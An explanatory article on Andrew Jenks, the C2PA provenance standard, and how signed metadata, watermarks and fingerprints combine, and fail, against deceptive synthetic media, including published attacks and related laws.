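# Andrew Jenks on provenance metadata, watermarks and deepfake detection

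## Who is Andrew Jenks, and what does he argue about synthetic media?

Andrew Jenks is Microsoft's director of media provenance and was the first chair of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body that six technology and media organizations founded in 2021. Provenance means the origin and edit history of a photograph, recording or video. C2PA publishes an open technical standard for attaching this information to a file and signing it cryptographically, so that later tampering can be detected. The signed record is called a Content Credential. Jenks argues that these records are an important part of the defense against deceptive synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video that AI has generated or modified, but that no technique, including his own, is enough by itself.

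### From copy protection to provenance

Jenks came to the subject from media security. On his undated Microsoft profile page, *Andrew Jenks*, he describes leading the media security team for Azure, the company's cloud service, and directing PlayReady, the rights-management software that more than a thousand streaming services use to protect their content. He has also represented Microsoft on the industry bodies behind Blu-ray discs and their copy protection. Like provenance work, rights management depends on cryptography, has to assume hostile users, and fails unless rival companies agree on a format.

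The provenance work began with a question at Davos, as Eric Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, recounted on a Microsoft blog in February 2021. Two years earlier, the director of a news organization had watched several deepfake videos of political leaders with him and asked what they could do about them. Horvitz sketched a system that would combine watermarks with strong security and a record of permitted changes. He then asked a group of Microsoft researchers whether they could build it to cover the whole route from the camera's sensor to the viewer's screen. Their work became Authentication of Media via Provenance (AMP), and Horvitz credits Jenks among its developers. According to Technology Record (2025), a publisher using AMP uploads a manifest (a record about one piece of media) to a central database, where a browser can later find it and help check that the media is intact.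 Horvitz's first sketch already included watermarks, so the idea of combining techniques predates C2PA and did not come from Jenks alone.

Microsoft, the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and The New York Times set up Project Origin in 2020 to work on provenance for journalism. Adobe was leading a parallel effort, the Content Authenticity Initiative, for photographers and other creators. On February 22, 2021, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, an image authentication company, founded C2PA to combine the two efforts into a single standard. C2PA's membership agreement names Jenks as initial chairperson. The agreement uses a template from the Joint Development Foundation, which provides the legal structure for such projects. The chairperson's job included leading the steering committee, organizing its votes, identifying new working groups and managing the finances.

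C2PA released a draft of its specification in September 2021 and announced the final version the following January. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee during 2024, according to C2PA's *News*. In 2025, Jenks put the membership at over 250 organizations. In February 2026, C2PA (2026) reported a much broader count of more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of Content Credentials.

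Jenks no longer chairs C2PA. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, still listed him as chair on its speaker page, *Andrew Jenks*, for an event planned for November 2025. By July 27, 2026, C2PA (2026) was quoting Clement Wolf as its chair, so Wolf probably took over between those dates. Wolf is director of responsible AI strategy in Google's trust and safety group, according to ITIF's *Clement Wolf*. Jenks was still at Microsoft in January 2026, the date on *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a long technical report he wrote with eleven others.

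### One photograph, four techniques

Suppose a local newspaper publishes a photograph of a flooded bridge, and copies circulate online. Provenance metadata is information attached to the photograph's file about where the picture came from and how people edited it. An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels, often containing an identifier that links to a fuller record. A fingerprint is a code that software computes from how the picture looks, and it stays similar when someone shrinks or lightly edits a copy. A detector is software that estimates from the picture itself whether AI made it, without relying on marks added on purpose.

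The first three are useful only if the newspaper has attached the metadata, embedded the watermark, or stored the fingerprint in a database in advance. People keep asking for detectors despite their errors because a detector can check a picture without this preparation, even if it comes from a stranger who hopes to deceive.

### What he has argued since 2023

In March 2023 Jenks spoke at an event on deepfakes and democracy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. The transcript, *We Hold These Truths*, contains his plainest statement on the limits of any one technique. He described provenance as a way to bind basic facts to a piece of media, such as who published it or where it was captured, so that nobody can forge them. He said labeling authentic material would not be enough, because well-meaning people also make things up, and parody, satire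 and other creative work need honest labels too. He added that C2PA was about to extend its standard to describe how generative AI had made content. But neither C2PA's technique nor any other would be sufficient to mitigate deepfakes, which he said required "an ecosystem wide solution for an ecosystem wide problem."

Jenks's remark can be read as a call for more participants at least as easily as a call for more techniques. He had just been describing C2PA's membership, which included nonprofit groups, news organizations and companies that deliver content across the internet, and his talk did not mention watermarks or fingerprints. Another speaker, Matthew Turek of DARPA, the US military's research agency, made the more technical argument. He pointed out that provenance would have to reach the phone's processor, the operating system, the apps, the cloud and the social media platforms before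 the chain was complete. Because that would take a while, he wanted "defense in depth" in the meantime, with image-analysis methods of the kind DARPA was developing to cover the gaps.

At the event, Jenks also showed an application, built on the C2PA standard and Microsoft's cloud, that a Ukrainian group called the Anti-Corruption Headquarters was using to photograph damage to cultural sites. The aim, he said, was to let people document what they saw without bad actors being able to claim later that the pictures had been altered. Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, a former US diplomat who had worked on the war in Syria, recalled bad-faith actors at the UN Security Council and elsewhere dismissing real phone footage as fake.

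An obvious objection is that people who make deceptive media are unlikely to label it. Axios' *Inside the battle to label digital content as AI-generated media spreads* (2024) raised this when Google joined C2PA, a move Jenks called "an important validation" of the coalition's approach. Labels therefore have to be common enough on trustworthy material that unlabeled material stands out. Andy Parsons, who runs the Content Authenticity Initiative at Adobe, had made a similar point at the 2023 event, predicting that consumers would learn to be skeptical of content without provenance. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on very wide adoption, and until that happens it casts suspicion on honest pictures without credentials. Young and colleagues acknowledge the danger and call for research and media literacy to keep people from discrediting such pictures.

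By the end of 2024, Jenks had said on a podcast, summarized in Avid's *Transparency and Trust* (2024), that asking whether AI had created an image was "passe" and that the real issue was now which parts AI had altered. In an interview the following spring, written up by Smith in *Fighting the fakes* (2025), he told Technology Record (2025) that Content Credentials are stronger when combined with watermarking and fingerprinting. Together, these make a "durable" credential, which people can find again after the metadata is gone. He compared this multilayered approach to the usual practice in security and privacy.

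He was just as insistent on public education, for everyone from children to senior citizens, because people no longer consume media as they did even five years earlier. Microsoft's strategy, as he set it out, had six parts:

- a strong safety architecture;
- durable provenance and watermarking;
- safeguards against abuse of the company's services;
- collaboration across industry and with governments and civil society;
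- new legislation;
- public awareness and education.

That list has no separate entry for detection, but Jenks did not dismiss it. Elsewhere in the interview he said that technology "like tools and classifiers" could supply some of the transparency audiences need, and a detector is one kind of classifier. He did not say how much to rely on detection. The interview was also friendly. Smith puts no critic's objections to him in the article, and the publisher produces the magazine "with the support and guidance of Microsoft", according to the notice beneath Technology Record's *Microsoft study highlights role of media provenance in tackling digital deception* (2026).

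The 2026 report is blunter. It is based on a study that Microsoft ran over several months in 2025, with contributors from security, AI, social science and policy. One stated purpose was to prevent overconfidence in tools that the company had helped invent. Jessica Young and colleagues conclude that no foolproof method exists. They favor signed metadata linked to an invisible watermark, keep fingerprints mainly for manual investigation, and give AI detectors a "complementary role." They give the methods less equal roles than Jenks had a year earlier, when he mentioned watermarking and fingerprinting together. Jenks is third of the twelve listed authors, and Young and Horvitz are the report's two contacts. Outsiders can't tell which judgments began with him, or whether he would state each of them as strongly on his own.

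### Transparency and trust

Jenks told the 2023 audience that people confuse transparency with trust all the time. He said trust "flows from the user backwards", meaning that readers decide whether to trust a newspaper. In his view, the newspaper owes them transparency, so that readers who trust it can be sure a picture really came from it.

If the newspaper signed the photograph of the flooded bridge, a reader with the right software can confirm that the signature is the newspaper's and that the file has not changed since. The reader still has to decide whether this newspaper checks its pictures. The credential would also validate if the photograph showed last year's flood under this year's caption, or if the photographer had staged the scene. Young and colleagues write that validated provenance "is not proof that the content is true." The signature keeps anyone from altering the signer's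 statements about the file unnoticed, but those statements may have been wrong from the start.

Beth Van Schaack, then the US ambassador-at-large for global criminal justice, explained at the same event how locked metadata could help in a war-crimes case. If investigators can show the court when and where someone took a picture, and with which device, the two sides can still argue about what it depicts, but they no longer have to argue about whether it is authentic. Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026), writing from the television industry, reach a similar view in *Why Content Provenance Won't Solve the Trust Problem*. They say provenance makes media more transparent and its makers more accountable, but people still have to decide what to believe.

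This makes Jenks's position more modest than it can sound and easier to defend, but it leaves readers to judge whether to trust the signer. A signature from a familiar newspaper is useful, but one from an unknown person's phone may show that the file is unaltered while giving a stranger little reason to believe the phone's owner. That probably explains why education keeps coming up when Jenks talks about technology. His position is in some tension with the way C2PA presents its product. When C2PA introduced an official icon for Content Credentials in October 2023, Jenks said that it would help consumers make "quick, informed, and necessary decisions," but people who only glance at the icon are likely to take "signed" to mean "true".

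### The two claims and his interest in them

Two of the claims in this work can be tested. The first is that no single technique is enough against synthetic media. Jenks has said this himself, in general terms in 2023 and naming the techniques in 2025, though the detailed case is in the co-written report. The second is that after-the-fact detection can't be relied on to keep pace with the systems that generate fakes. Jenks spoke on the subject in 2024 at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, but the detailed argument for giving detectors only a supporting role is the joint work of the report's twelve authors.

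Jenks has an obvious interest in both. He directs Microsoft's investments in provenance, and he chaired C2PA, whose standard he was recommending, for most of its existence. Microsoft is a founding member with a seat on its steering committee. If detectors cannot keep up, the case for signed records grows stronger. The claim that no technique is enough also covers C2PA's own standard, and the Microsoft report concedes that ordinary users can strip a credential from a file with a screenshot. But C2PA remains central to the durable credential that Jenks recommends, because the watermark and the fingerprint are there mainly to lead back to a C2PA manifest.

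## How do signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints work together?

A durable Content Credential stores nearly all its information in the signed manifest and very little in the watermark and the fingerprint, which each have their own weaknesses.

### Signed metadata

When the newspaper publishes its photograph of the flooded bridge, its software writes a manifest. The manifest contains assertions, which are individual statements about the picture, such as that a certain camera captured it or that an editor cropped it. A picture made from several others can also carry their manifests, which preserves the history of each part. The software bundles the assertions and signs them with the newspaper's private key. Only someone with that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it using the newspaper's public certificate.

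One assertion ties the manifest to this particular file. It contains the hard hash, a code that software computes from the file's content with a function such as SHA-256. If a single pixel changes, the code changes completely. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, requires a value that matches only this file, not a resized or re-encoded version. A validator checks that the signer is on a list of trusted signers, recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If everything agrees, the picture is the one the newspaper signed. The hash doesn't protect parts of the file that the signer leaves out of it, which is how Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, could change the GPS location in a phone's signed photograph without a validator detecting it.

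The manifest offers more detail and certainty than a watermark or fingerprint, but it is easy to lose. Besides screenshots, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists re-encoding and "most upload paths" as ways to strip it. An attacker can also replace the manifest with a different one. Readers can infer almost nothing from a missing manifest, because most pictures never had one.

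### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive a screenshot. TrustMark, an open-source watermark from Adobe, for example, uses a neural network to turn a picture and a string of bits into a faint pattern, which the software blends into the picture. A second network reads the bits back. Adobe's researchers trained the two together, damaging the pictures with 18 kinds of simulated noise before the second network read them, so that the pattern would withstand ordinary processing and still be hard to see.

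Collomosse and Parsons (2024), in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!*, report that TrustMark reads about 96% of the bits correctly. Because a single wrong bit in an identifier points to the wrong record, they use 28 of the watermark's 100 bits to correct up to four errors, leaving 72 for the identifier. This allows 2^72 identifiers, or about 4.7 × 10^21, which is far more than there are photographs in the world. A manifest is too large to fit in those 72 bits, which are only nine bytes.

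Some watermarks hold more data. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested openly available methods in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, and those that carried data held between 16 and 1,024 bits. But adding more data may reduce the quality of the picture, increase reading errors or make the watermark easier to destroy, according to the survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025).

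Detectors also find watermarks that aren't there. In tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, the error-correcting detector of each TrustMark version reported a watermark in between 5.9% and 15.3% of unmarked images. They used only 85 images, so the exact rates are uncertain, but they are much too high to justify labeling a picture on the basis of a detection alone. The researchers recommend checking for the specific payload that the verifier expects, which works for a newspaper checking its own photograph. A stranger's browser has no expected payload to check for, so it has to look up whatever identifier it reads and rely on later checks to reject false detections.

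People also attack watermarks deliberately. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof that attackers can remove invisible watermarks from the pixels by adding noise to an image and then reconstructing it. Forgery is harder, but Young and colleagues consider it possible, especially with the help of machine learning. An attacker would copy the pattern from one picture into another, and the detector would then find a genuine identifier that belongs to the wrong picture. Keeping the detector secret would make both attacks more difficult, but then the public couldn't check pictures for watermarks. If the detector is public, an attacker can keep altering a picture and testing it until the watermark disappears. Collomosse and Parsons accept that people will strip and forge open watermarks, and they design the rest of their system accordingly.

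### Fingerprints

Software computes a fingerprint from a picture without adding anything to it, so there is nothing to strip. Meta's PDQ shrinks a picture to a 64 by 64 grid of brightness values and summarizes the broad pattern of light and dark in 256 bits. Software then counts the bits that differ between two fingerprints and treats a small enough number as a match. Adobe uses a neural network that its researchers trained to ignore recompression and resizing but react to real edits. In 2024 Collomosse and Parsons wrote that Adobe was fingerprinting many millions of AI-generated images a day. Fingerprinting also works on archived pictures that nobody watermarked.

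It is hard to choose how small the number must be to count as a match. A threshold loose enough to accept a blurry copy will also accept some pictures that are only similar, and a bigger database contains more of those. If one comparison in ten million gives a false match, a search through one million pictures produces 10^6 × 10^-7 = 0.1 false matches on average, or about one for every ten searches. A search through ten million pictures produces about one.

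Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore say that services holding millions of items need a false-match rate of at most one in ten million. At that rate, the best fingerprint they tested recognized 75.5% of altered images, and the best one with a license and training data suitable for commercial use recognized 65.0%. Most of the false matches came from near-copies in the product-photo catalog they used for testing. A news archive with twenty photos of the same bridge taken from the same spot would probably have a similar problem.

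Fingerprinting also requires the publisher to maintain a database, which for video may hold a code for every frame. If people are going to review the matches, the publisher has to store thumbnails too. Young and colleagues add that it may be impossible to convert an old database when its fingerprinting method becomes insecure. Collomosse and Parsons consider fingerprint searches impractical for ordinary browsing. A browser would have to query the database for every picture that lacked metadata. These queries would burden the database and create a privacy problem for the reader, and most would find no manifest.

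### Making a durable credential and finding it again

Collomosse and Parsons call metadata, watermarking and fingerprinting the "three pillars of provenance" and argue that each is insufficient alone. Both men worked for Adobe, so they had an interest much like Jenks's. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes how to make one:

1. Embed a watermark containing a short identifier and an indication of where the manifest will be.
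2. Compute a fingerprint of the picture.
3. Add the identifier and the fingerprint to the manifest, next to the picture's history.
4. Sign the manifest and attach it to the file.
5. Store a copy of the manifest online.

The watermark has to be added before the hard hash is computed, because it changes the pixels and an earlier hash would never match. Watermarks can also change fingerprints. When Kazempourradi and colleagues embedded watermarks, the change in the ISCC code, an internationally standardized fingerprint, exceeded the match threshold for 62.0% of images.

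Suppose a reader sees the bridge photograph on a social media site that has removed the manifest. In Collomosse and Parsons's design, a browser extension detects the watermark, which shows that a manifest probably exists, and reads the identifier. It then checks a directory to find which manifest store has the record. They built this directory on a blockchain, at a cost of less than a tenth of a cent per entry, because they thought it unrealistic for one store to serve all the world's images. C2PA now publishes a standard format for such queries, and Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* offers a lookup for pictures with TrustMark watermarks. By September 2026, C2PA's list of recognized methods had 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints.

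After downloading the manifest, the extension computes a fingerprint of the picture on the screen and compares it with the one in the manifest. If an attacker has copied the bridge photograph's watermark onto a picture of a riot, the fingerprints will differ and the check will fail. If the fingerprints match, the software verifies the signature and the extension displays the newspaper's record beside the picture.

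The watermark helps when metadata is lost, and the manifest holds information that doesn't fit in the watermark. The fingerprint exposes a forged watermark, and the newspaper's signature prevents anyone from replacing the fingerprint undetected. But the stored fingerprint creates a risk, because attackers have reconstructed recognizable images from several kinds of fingerprint. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes replacing it with a cryptographic proof that shows the two fingerprints are close without revealing the stored one.

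Even in this design, the fingerprint plays a smaller role than the signed metadata or the watermark. C2PA's implementation guidance describes it as "only" an automated visual check, while software uses the watermark to search. If a picture has neither a manifest nor a watermark, software can search by fingerprint, but C2PA recommends that the user then review the results by eye.

When Kazempourradi and colleagues tested watermarks and fingerprints on the same attacked images, at least one of the two worked for 69% of the copies. That falls short of the Content Authenticity Initiative's claim that combining signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints makes reliable provenance available "no matter where a piece of content goes." Still, the two methods often failed on different copies, which is a good argument for using both. The researchers tested only openly available methods, so commercial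 ones may do better, and the figure depends on how badly the attacks had damaged the copies. Recovery also requires someone to have stored the manifest online, which the Content Authenticity Initiative acknowledges a photojournalist worried about privacy may not want.

### Which results justify high confidence?

After finding a manifest, the validator still has to decide what it proves about the picture. Young and colleagues examined this question in their 2026 report for Microsoft. They assumed favorable conditions, in which a secure cloud service creates and signs the media, applies all three techniques, and keeps databases that link every watermark and fingerprint to its manifest.

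They then listed what a validator might find. An attached manifest may match the file, fail to match it, or be missing. A watermark may lead to a stored manifest whose hard hash matches, to one whose hash doesn't match, or to no manifest. It may also be unreadable, or go unchecked because the service is unavailable. A fingerprint has the same five possible outcomes. That makes 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 combinations, of which the authors kept 60 as possible results of attacks and errors.

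Only 20 of the 60 earn high confidence, and they come down to two routes:

- **The attached manifest is valid and its hard hash matches the file.** This accounts for 16 combinations. The watermark and fingerprint results make no difference to any of them.
- **The watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hard hash matches the file.** This accounts for the other four. In two of them the file has no manifest, and in two it has one that doesn't match, for example because an attacker replaced the original.

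The numbers count kinds of result and don't measure how often each occurs, so they don't mean that a third of pictures can be validated. Young and colleagues expect most files to fail every check until C2PA is more common.

Both routes end with a hard hash, so the high-confidence cases don't need the fingerprint to guard against forged watermarks. A watermark copied from another picture leads to a manifest whose hash can't match. In two of the four watermark combinations, confidence is high even though the validator has no access to the fingerprint service.

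A fingerprint match alone does not justify high confidence. Young and colleagues point out that one search can return several matches, that different pictures can share a fingerprint, and that attackers can alter pixels to create a false match or prevent a true one. A small edit may also change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint. They therefore reserve fingerprints for manual forensics, where an investigator can compare two versions and look for edits. Fingerprints are already used for related purposes in PhotoDNA, which finds known child abuse images, and Google's Content ID, which finds copyrighted material.

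The report's low confidence in some fingerprint matches is hard to justify. In several of the combinations, a fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose hard hash matches the file, yet the report rates confidence as low or "lowest" until a person has reviewed the match. The reason given in the table is that the result depends on how fine-grained the fingerprints are. But a matching hard hash and a valid signature prove the same thing however the validator found the manifest, and the report itself attributes full confidence to the cryptography. The low rating matters most for publishers who rely on fingerprints alone, perhaps because they publish purely black-and-white images, for which the report says robust watermarks are lacking. It matters little where a watermark is available, because the watermark should still be readable in an unaltered file.

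### Three copies of the flooded bridge

Suppose that the newspaper gives its photograph a durable credential on a secure server, and three copies go into circulation. One is untouched. Another has lost its manifest, but nothing else in the file has changed. The last is a screenshot, or a version that a social media site has shrunk and recompressed. The combinations in the report's appendix give these results:

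| Copy | What the validator finds | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Attached manifest is valid and the hard hash matches | Media validates | High |
| Manifest stripped, content unchanged | Watermark leads to the stored manifest and the hard hash matches | Match | High |
| Screenshot or recompressed, watermark readable | Watermark leads to the stored manifest, the fingerprint matches, but the hard hash doesn't | Media modified | Low |
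| Screenshot or recompressed, watermark lost | Fingerprint leads to the stored manifest, but the hard hash doesn't match | Media modified | Lowest |
| Screenshot or recompressed, watermark lost and no fingerprint match | Nothing | Indeterminate | Provenance cannot be asserted |

The screenshot may look identical to the original, and the validator may find the right manifest. But if someone had repainted the water-level marker on the bridge in the image to make the flood look worse, the watermark could survive and the fingerprint might still match. The hard hash would fail, as it does for the honest screenshot, so the automated checks would return the same result for both.

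Unfortunately, the screenshot is also the copy whose provenance most needs recovering. According to C2PA's guidance, social media sites commonly change a picture's resolution or quality when they display it. Copies that have lost only their manifest are therefore probably much less common there than recompressed ones, so the watermark's high-confidence route covers a fairly narrow case.

This leads to a disagreement about what to show people. Collomosse and Parsons's extension displays the recovered credential beside a picture on social media once the fingerprint check has passed. In one of C2PA's examples, a reader learns from a recovered manifest that a screenshot shows an AI-generated image. Young and colleagues would rate that result as low confidence, and they recommend that public validation tools consider showing only high-confidence results. Showing only high-confidence results would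 leave many social media pictures with no visible provenance, but showing lower-confidence ones too would sometimes put a newspaper's name beside a doctored photograph. It seems better to show the recovered record with a plain warning that this copy differs from the signed one. Young and colleagues allow that, provided the display clearly separates it from a high-confidence result.

The word "durable", which Jenks used when he endorsed these credentials in 2025, describes the link between a picture and its record. One round of recompression still destroys the proof that the picture is unchanged. *Content Credentials* (2025), the NSA's joint guidance with Australian, Canadian and British security agencies, describes the watermark and fingerprint as extra layers for preserving and retrieving the credential. If the recovered manifest includes a thumbnail of the signed photograph, a reader can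 still compare it with the screenshot and may notice that the water-level marker has changed.

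## Where does the combination still fail?

Adding layers helps most when a record is missing, and much less when it is present but misleading. If a social media site strips the manifest from the flooded-bridge photograph, the watermark can lead back to a stored copy.

### When the layers contradict each other

In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced files whose manifests and watermarks conflict. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available image model, and gave each an invisible watermark marking it as AI-generated. They then signed copies with one of two manifests. One disclosed that AI had made the image, while the other described an edit in a photo editor and omitted the field for disclosing AI. C2PA's specification doesn't require signers to fill in that field, so the second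 manifest was as valid as the first. Each misleading copy passed both checks, because its signature verified and the detector found the watermark.

When the researchers submitted a misleading copy to the Content Credentials Verify website, the site displayed the image as human-edited and did not mention AI. Its only warning was about the certificate, which the researchers had made themselves. A certificate from a trusted issuer would have removed that warning.

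Their remedy is to have software read both layers and compare them. If a valid manifest doesn't disclose AI but the watermark indicates it, the software flags the file. They tested this on 3,500 files, 500 in each of seven conditions:

- no marks;
- a watermark only;
- a watermark and an honest manifest;
- a watermark and a misleading manifest;
- the same misleading combination after compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot, each tested separately.

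The software classified every file correctly, including all 2,000 contradictory ones. In the worst-affected copy, the detector read 90.2% of the watermark's 256 bits correctly, above the 75% the researchers required. If the bits read from an unmarked image were random, fewer than one image in a hundred trillion would reach 75%.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers knew which 256 bits to look for and controlled both the signing and the detection. They also used only one watermark and no camera photographs, so they did not measure how often the comparison would raise a false alarm about a real picture. SynthID, the watermark Google adds to its AI-generated images, has had this problem in public use. In October, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's checker had flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited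 with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the tool. In January, The Intercept (2026) had asked Google's Gemini chatbot to check one image several times. Gemini's first answer was that Google's AI had manipulated the image, but its third was that Google's AI hadn't made it.

If one of those politicians' photographs had carried a valid camera credential, comparing the layers would have flagged a contradiction, even though the credential was probably right. The comparison shows that something is wrong, but not which layer to believe. A newsroom can then investigate, but a platform that labels millions of pictures automatically needs a rule for choosing between the layers.

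Young and colleagues also recommend cross-checking, but only hard hashes. Their validator doesn't compare the signers' statements about AI, and it doesn't need the watermark once the attached manifest validates. Under that rule, a misleading image signed with a trusted certificate would validate with high confidence.

In fairness, the operator of the secure cloud service that their high-confidence results assume has no reason to hide its use of AI. They leave open how a validator should check that the provenance it finds is what it should expect, and suggest comparing manifests across databases. The check by Nemecek and colleagues is simpler and would catch some of these cases now, so it seems worth adding. Nemecek and colleagues also suggest that C2PA require signing software to look for existing watermarks before it issues a manifest. Neither measure works if someone has already removed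 the watermark. The researchers consider that case arguably more dangerous because the misleading manifest is then the only evidence left.

### A real photograph labeled as AI

A reversal attack makes authentic media appear synthetic, or synthetic media appear authentic. In the main example from Young and colleagues, an attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a real photograph. The tool then signs the result with a truthful statement that AI modified it.

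Suppose someone does this to the photograph of the flooded bridge and removes a twig from the water. A validator that reads only the watermark may label the picture as AI-generated or modified. A mayor who wants to avoid discussing flood defenses can then cite the label to dismiss the flood. Comparing the manifest with the watermark wouldn't expose the trick, because nobody has forged anything and the two match.

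Young and colleagues' answer is to show people more of the record. They want validators to display a thumbnail of the original image and mark the edited region. A reader could then see that the twig has gone and the bridge was flooded all along. Because a social media feed has little room for this, they also want platforms to let users download the full manifest or explore it with another tool.

This would work well against the twig only if the AI tool records the region, the platform keeps the manifest, and the reader looks at it. The thumbnail also shows only what someone gave the AI tool, and that picture could itself have been fake. If the newspaper's own signed original were in a shared database with its date, a validator could determine whether that picture was fake. Young and colleagues raise this possibility, but the shared system it needs doesn't exist yet.

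A chatbot's account of how an image was edited can be wrong, so it can't replace a signed record of the edits. In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) describes asking Gemini about a picture of Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and a McDonald's mascot. Gemini said that someone had added the mascot to a real photograph of the two men, but the entire picture was AI-generated.

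The opposite reversal gives an AI-generated image a manifest that describes it as a camera photograph. In the version Young and colleagues examine, the attacker signs with a certificate stolen from someone's device. Because the signature is valid and the hash matches, a validator catches this only if somebody has noticed the theft, reported it, and had the signer removed from the trusted list.

### Can people trust the device that signs?

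A cloud service can keep its signing software away from its users, but the owner of a personal computer can usually alter any program on it, including the one that writes manifests. Special hardware may stop anyone from copying the signing key, but it does little to stop another program from using it. Young and colleagues therefore conclude that conventional offline devices, including ordinary cameras, can't support high-confidence results.

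They find the problem "relatively tractable" on phones, because Android and iOS protect apps from each other and from the phone's owner, and can report whether the expected signing software is running unmodified. They also want secure signing to be widely available on devices, because people who document events in dangerous places often have no reliable internet connection.

C2PA handles these differences with assurance levels. Its conformance program, which began in 2025, certifies products and certificate issuers. A product's certificate can indicate how well the product protects the signing process. In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced that Google's Pixel Camera app had reached Assurance Level 2, the highest then defined. Pixel 10 phones add Content Credentials to every photograph taken with the app.

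In August 2026, the security researcher Buchanan (2026) showed in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that a compromised Android phone could sign an AI-generated image as an unedited Pixel Camera photograph. He also produced a fake video that YouTube labeled as captured with a camera. He argues that nobody can realistically fix the weakness on existing phones. He says he reported the problems at least 90 days before publishing. Google appears to have removed the label from that video afterward, but this did not fix the underlying weakness.

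This result considerably weakens the case for phones, because the phone's report that nobody had tampered with it was the main reason to trust it more than a computer. The assurance level describes how well a product is meant to resist attack, so it can't show that a particular phone is still secure. Young and colleagues suggest that validators find ways to discourage overreliance on manifests signed at a low security level, but this forgery came from an app with the top rating. Their procedure also stops once the attached manifest validates, so the watermark or fingerprint wouldn't expose the forgery.

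Apple announced a different design with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS, whom Apple briefed before the launch, explains it in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). In an optional mode, the camera sensor signs the raw image before the data leaves it. Apple's servers later check that signature, do the minimum processing needed to make the image viewable, and sign the result. An AI model also checks whether the raw data looks like the output of a real Apple sensor. If a camera's pictures drift too far from what its sensor should produce, Apple can revoke them all.

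Signing at the sensor leaves an attacker less software to interfere with, but if the camera photographs a screen showing a fake, the sensor will still produce a valid signature. Buchanan expected attackers to turn to such methods if Apple's signing proved stronger. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis checks for photographs of screens, as some specialist camera apps have done for a while.

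### What platforms and laws require

A layered record also depends on the platforms that carry it. In January 2026, Young and colleagues wrote that platforms displayed provenance in "vastly different" ways. Support has grown since then. In September, Sood (2026) reported in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that the Android messaging app could show Content Credentials for photos, videos and audio. The user has to press and hold the item, tap "Info" and look for a section on how it was made. This helps someone who is already suspicious, but most people probably won't look.

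California's AI Transparency Act is meant to make this support more consistent. Young and colleagues gave its timetable as of January 2026:

| Start | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI systems | Add a hidden disclosure to AI-generated or altered content, offer users a visible one, and provide a public tool to check for them |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data that follows recognized standards, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it |
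| January 2027 | Sites that host generative AI systems | Not knowingly offer systems that fail to add the required disclosures |
| January 2028 | Makers of cameras and other recording devices sold in the state | Give users the option of adding provenance data |

The act's disclosures must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. This favors using a watermark alongside metadata, but skilled attackers can remove watermarks too, so the feasibility qualification is important.

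Young and colleagues also worry about which provenance data platforms will display. The law covers data that follows any widely adopted specification from an established standards body, which could include ordinary unsigned photo metadata. Anyone can change the date in such metadata and make a photo of last year's flood look as if it were taken today. If a platform showed this metadata beside signed credentials without distinguishing them, it could make a false date look official.

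The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable format, as far as technically feasible. The requirement starts in August 2026, according to Young and colleagues. The accompanying code of practice sets out a way to comply. Its first draft, which the European Commission published in December 2025, called for several layers of marking because no single technique was sufficient, a view Jenks shares.

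Text is a particularly hard case for these rules. Signed metadata works only in formats that can hold it, such as PDFs and Microsoft Office documents, so it disappears when someone copies a paragraph into an email. A text watermark, a hidden pattern in the wording, can survive copying, but Young and colleagues warn that paraphrasing defeats it and that detection works poorly on short passages. People routinely copy and reword text, so a document can easily lose both marks without anyone attacking it.

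A mark that survives may also reveal too little. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, writes that the European rules led Anthropic to watermark its models' text. He objects that a simple label for AI use groups non-native English speakers and some disabled people, who have good reasons to use these tools, with people who use them to deceive.

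### Does a recoverable record endanger its maker?

WITNESS generally supports AI transparency rules but warns that badly designed provenance could become a means of surveillance. Masnick recounts a scenario from its report on C2PA and privacy, in which a documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled production software because her international distributors require it. When she installed the software, she entered her name, email address and country. Later she films corporate wrongdoing and wants to give the footage to investigative reporters anonymously. The provenance record could reveal who she is, even though she has never used AI.

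C2PA metadata can include times, locations, editing details and links to government identity documents (Fortune, 2025). Adding it is optional, but people who decline may find that others trust their work less. The filmmaker has even less choice, because her distributors require it.

Making the record recoverable helps a newspaper that wants credit for its photograph, but it strengthens this objection. If the source's details are only in the file's metadata, she can remove them by stripping it. If the footage also has a watermark that leads to a stored manifest, stripping the metadata no longer protects her, because anyone with access to the manifest store could recover the record from a copy that the reporters publish.

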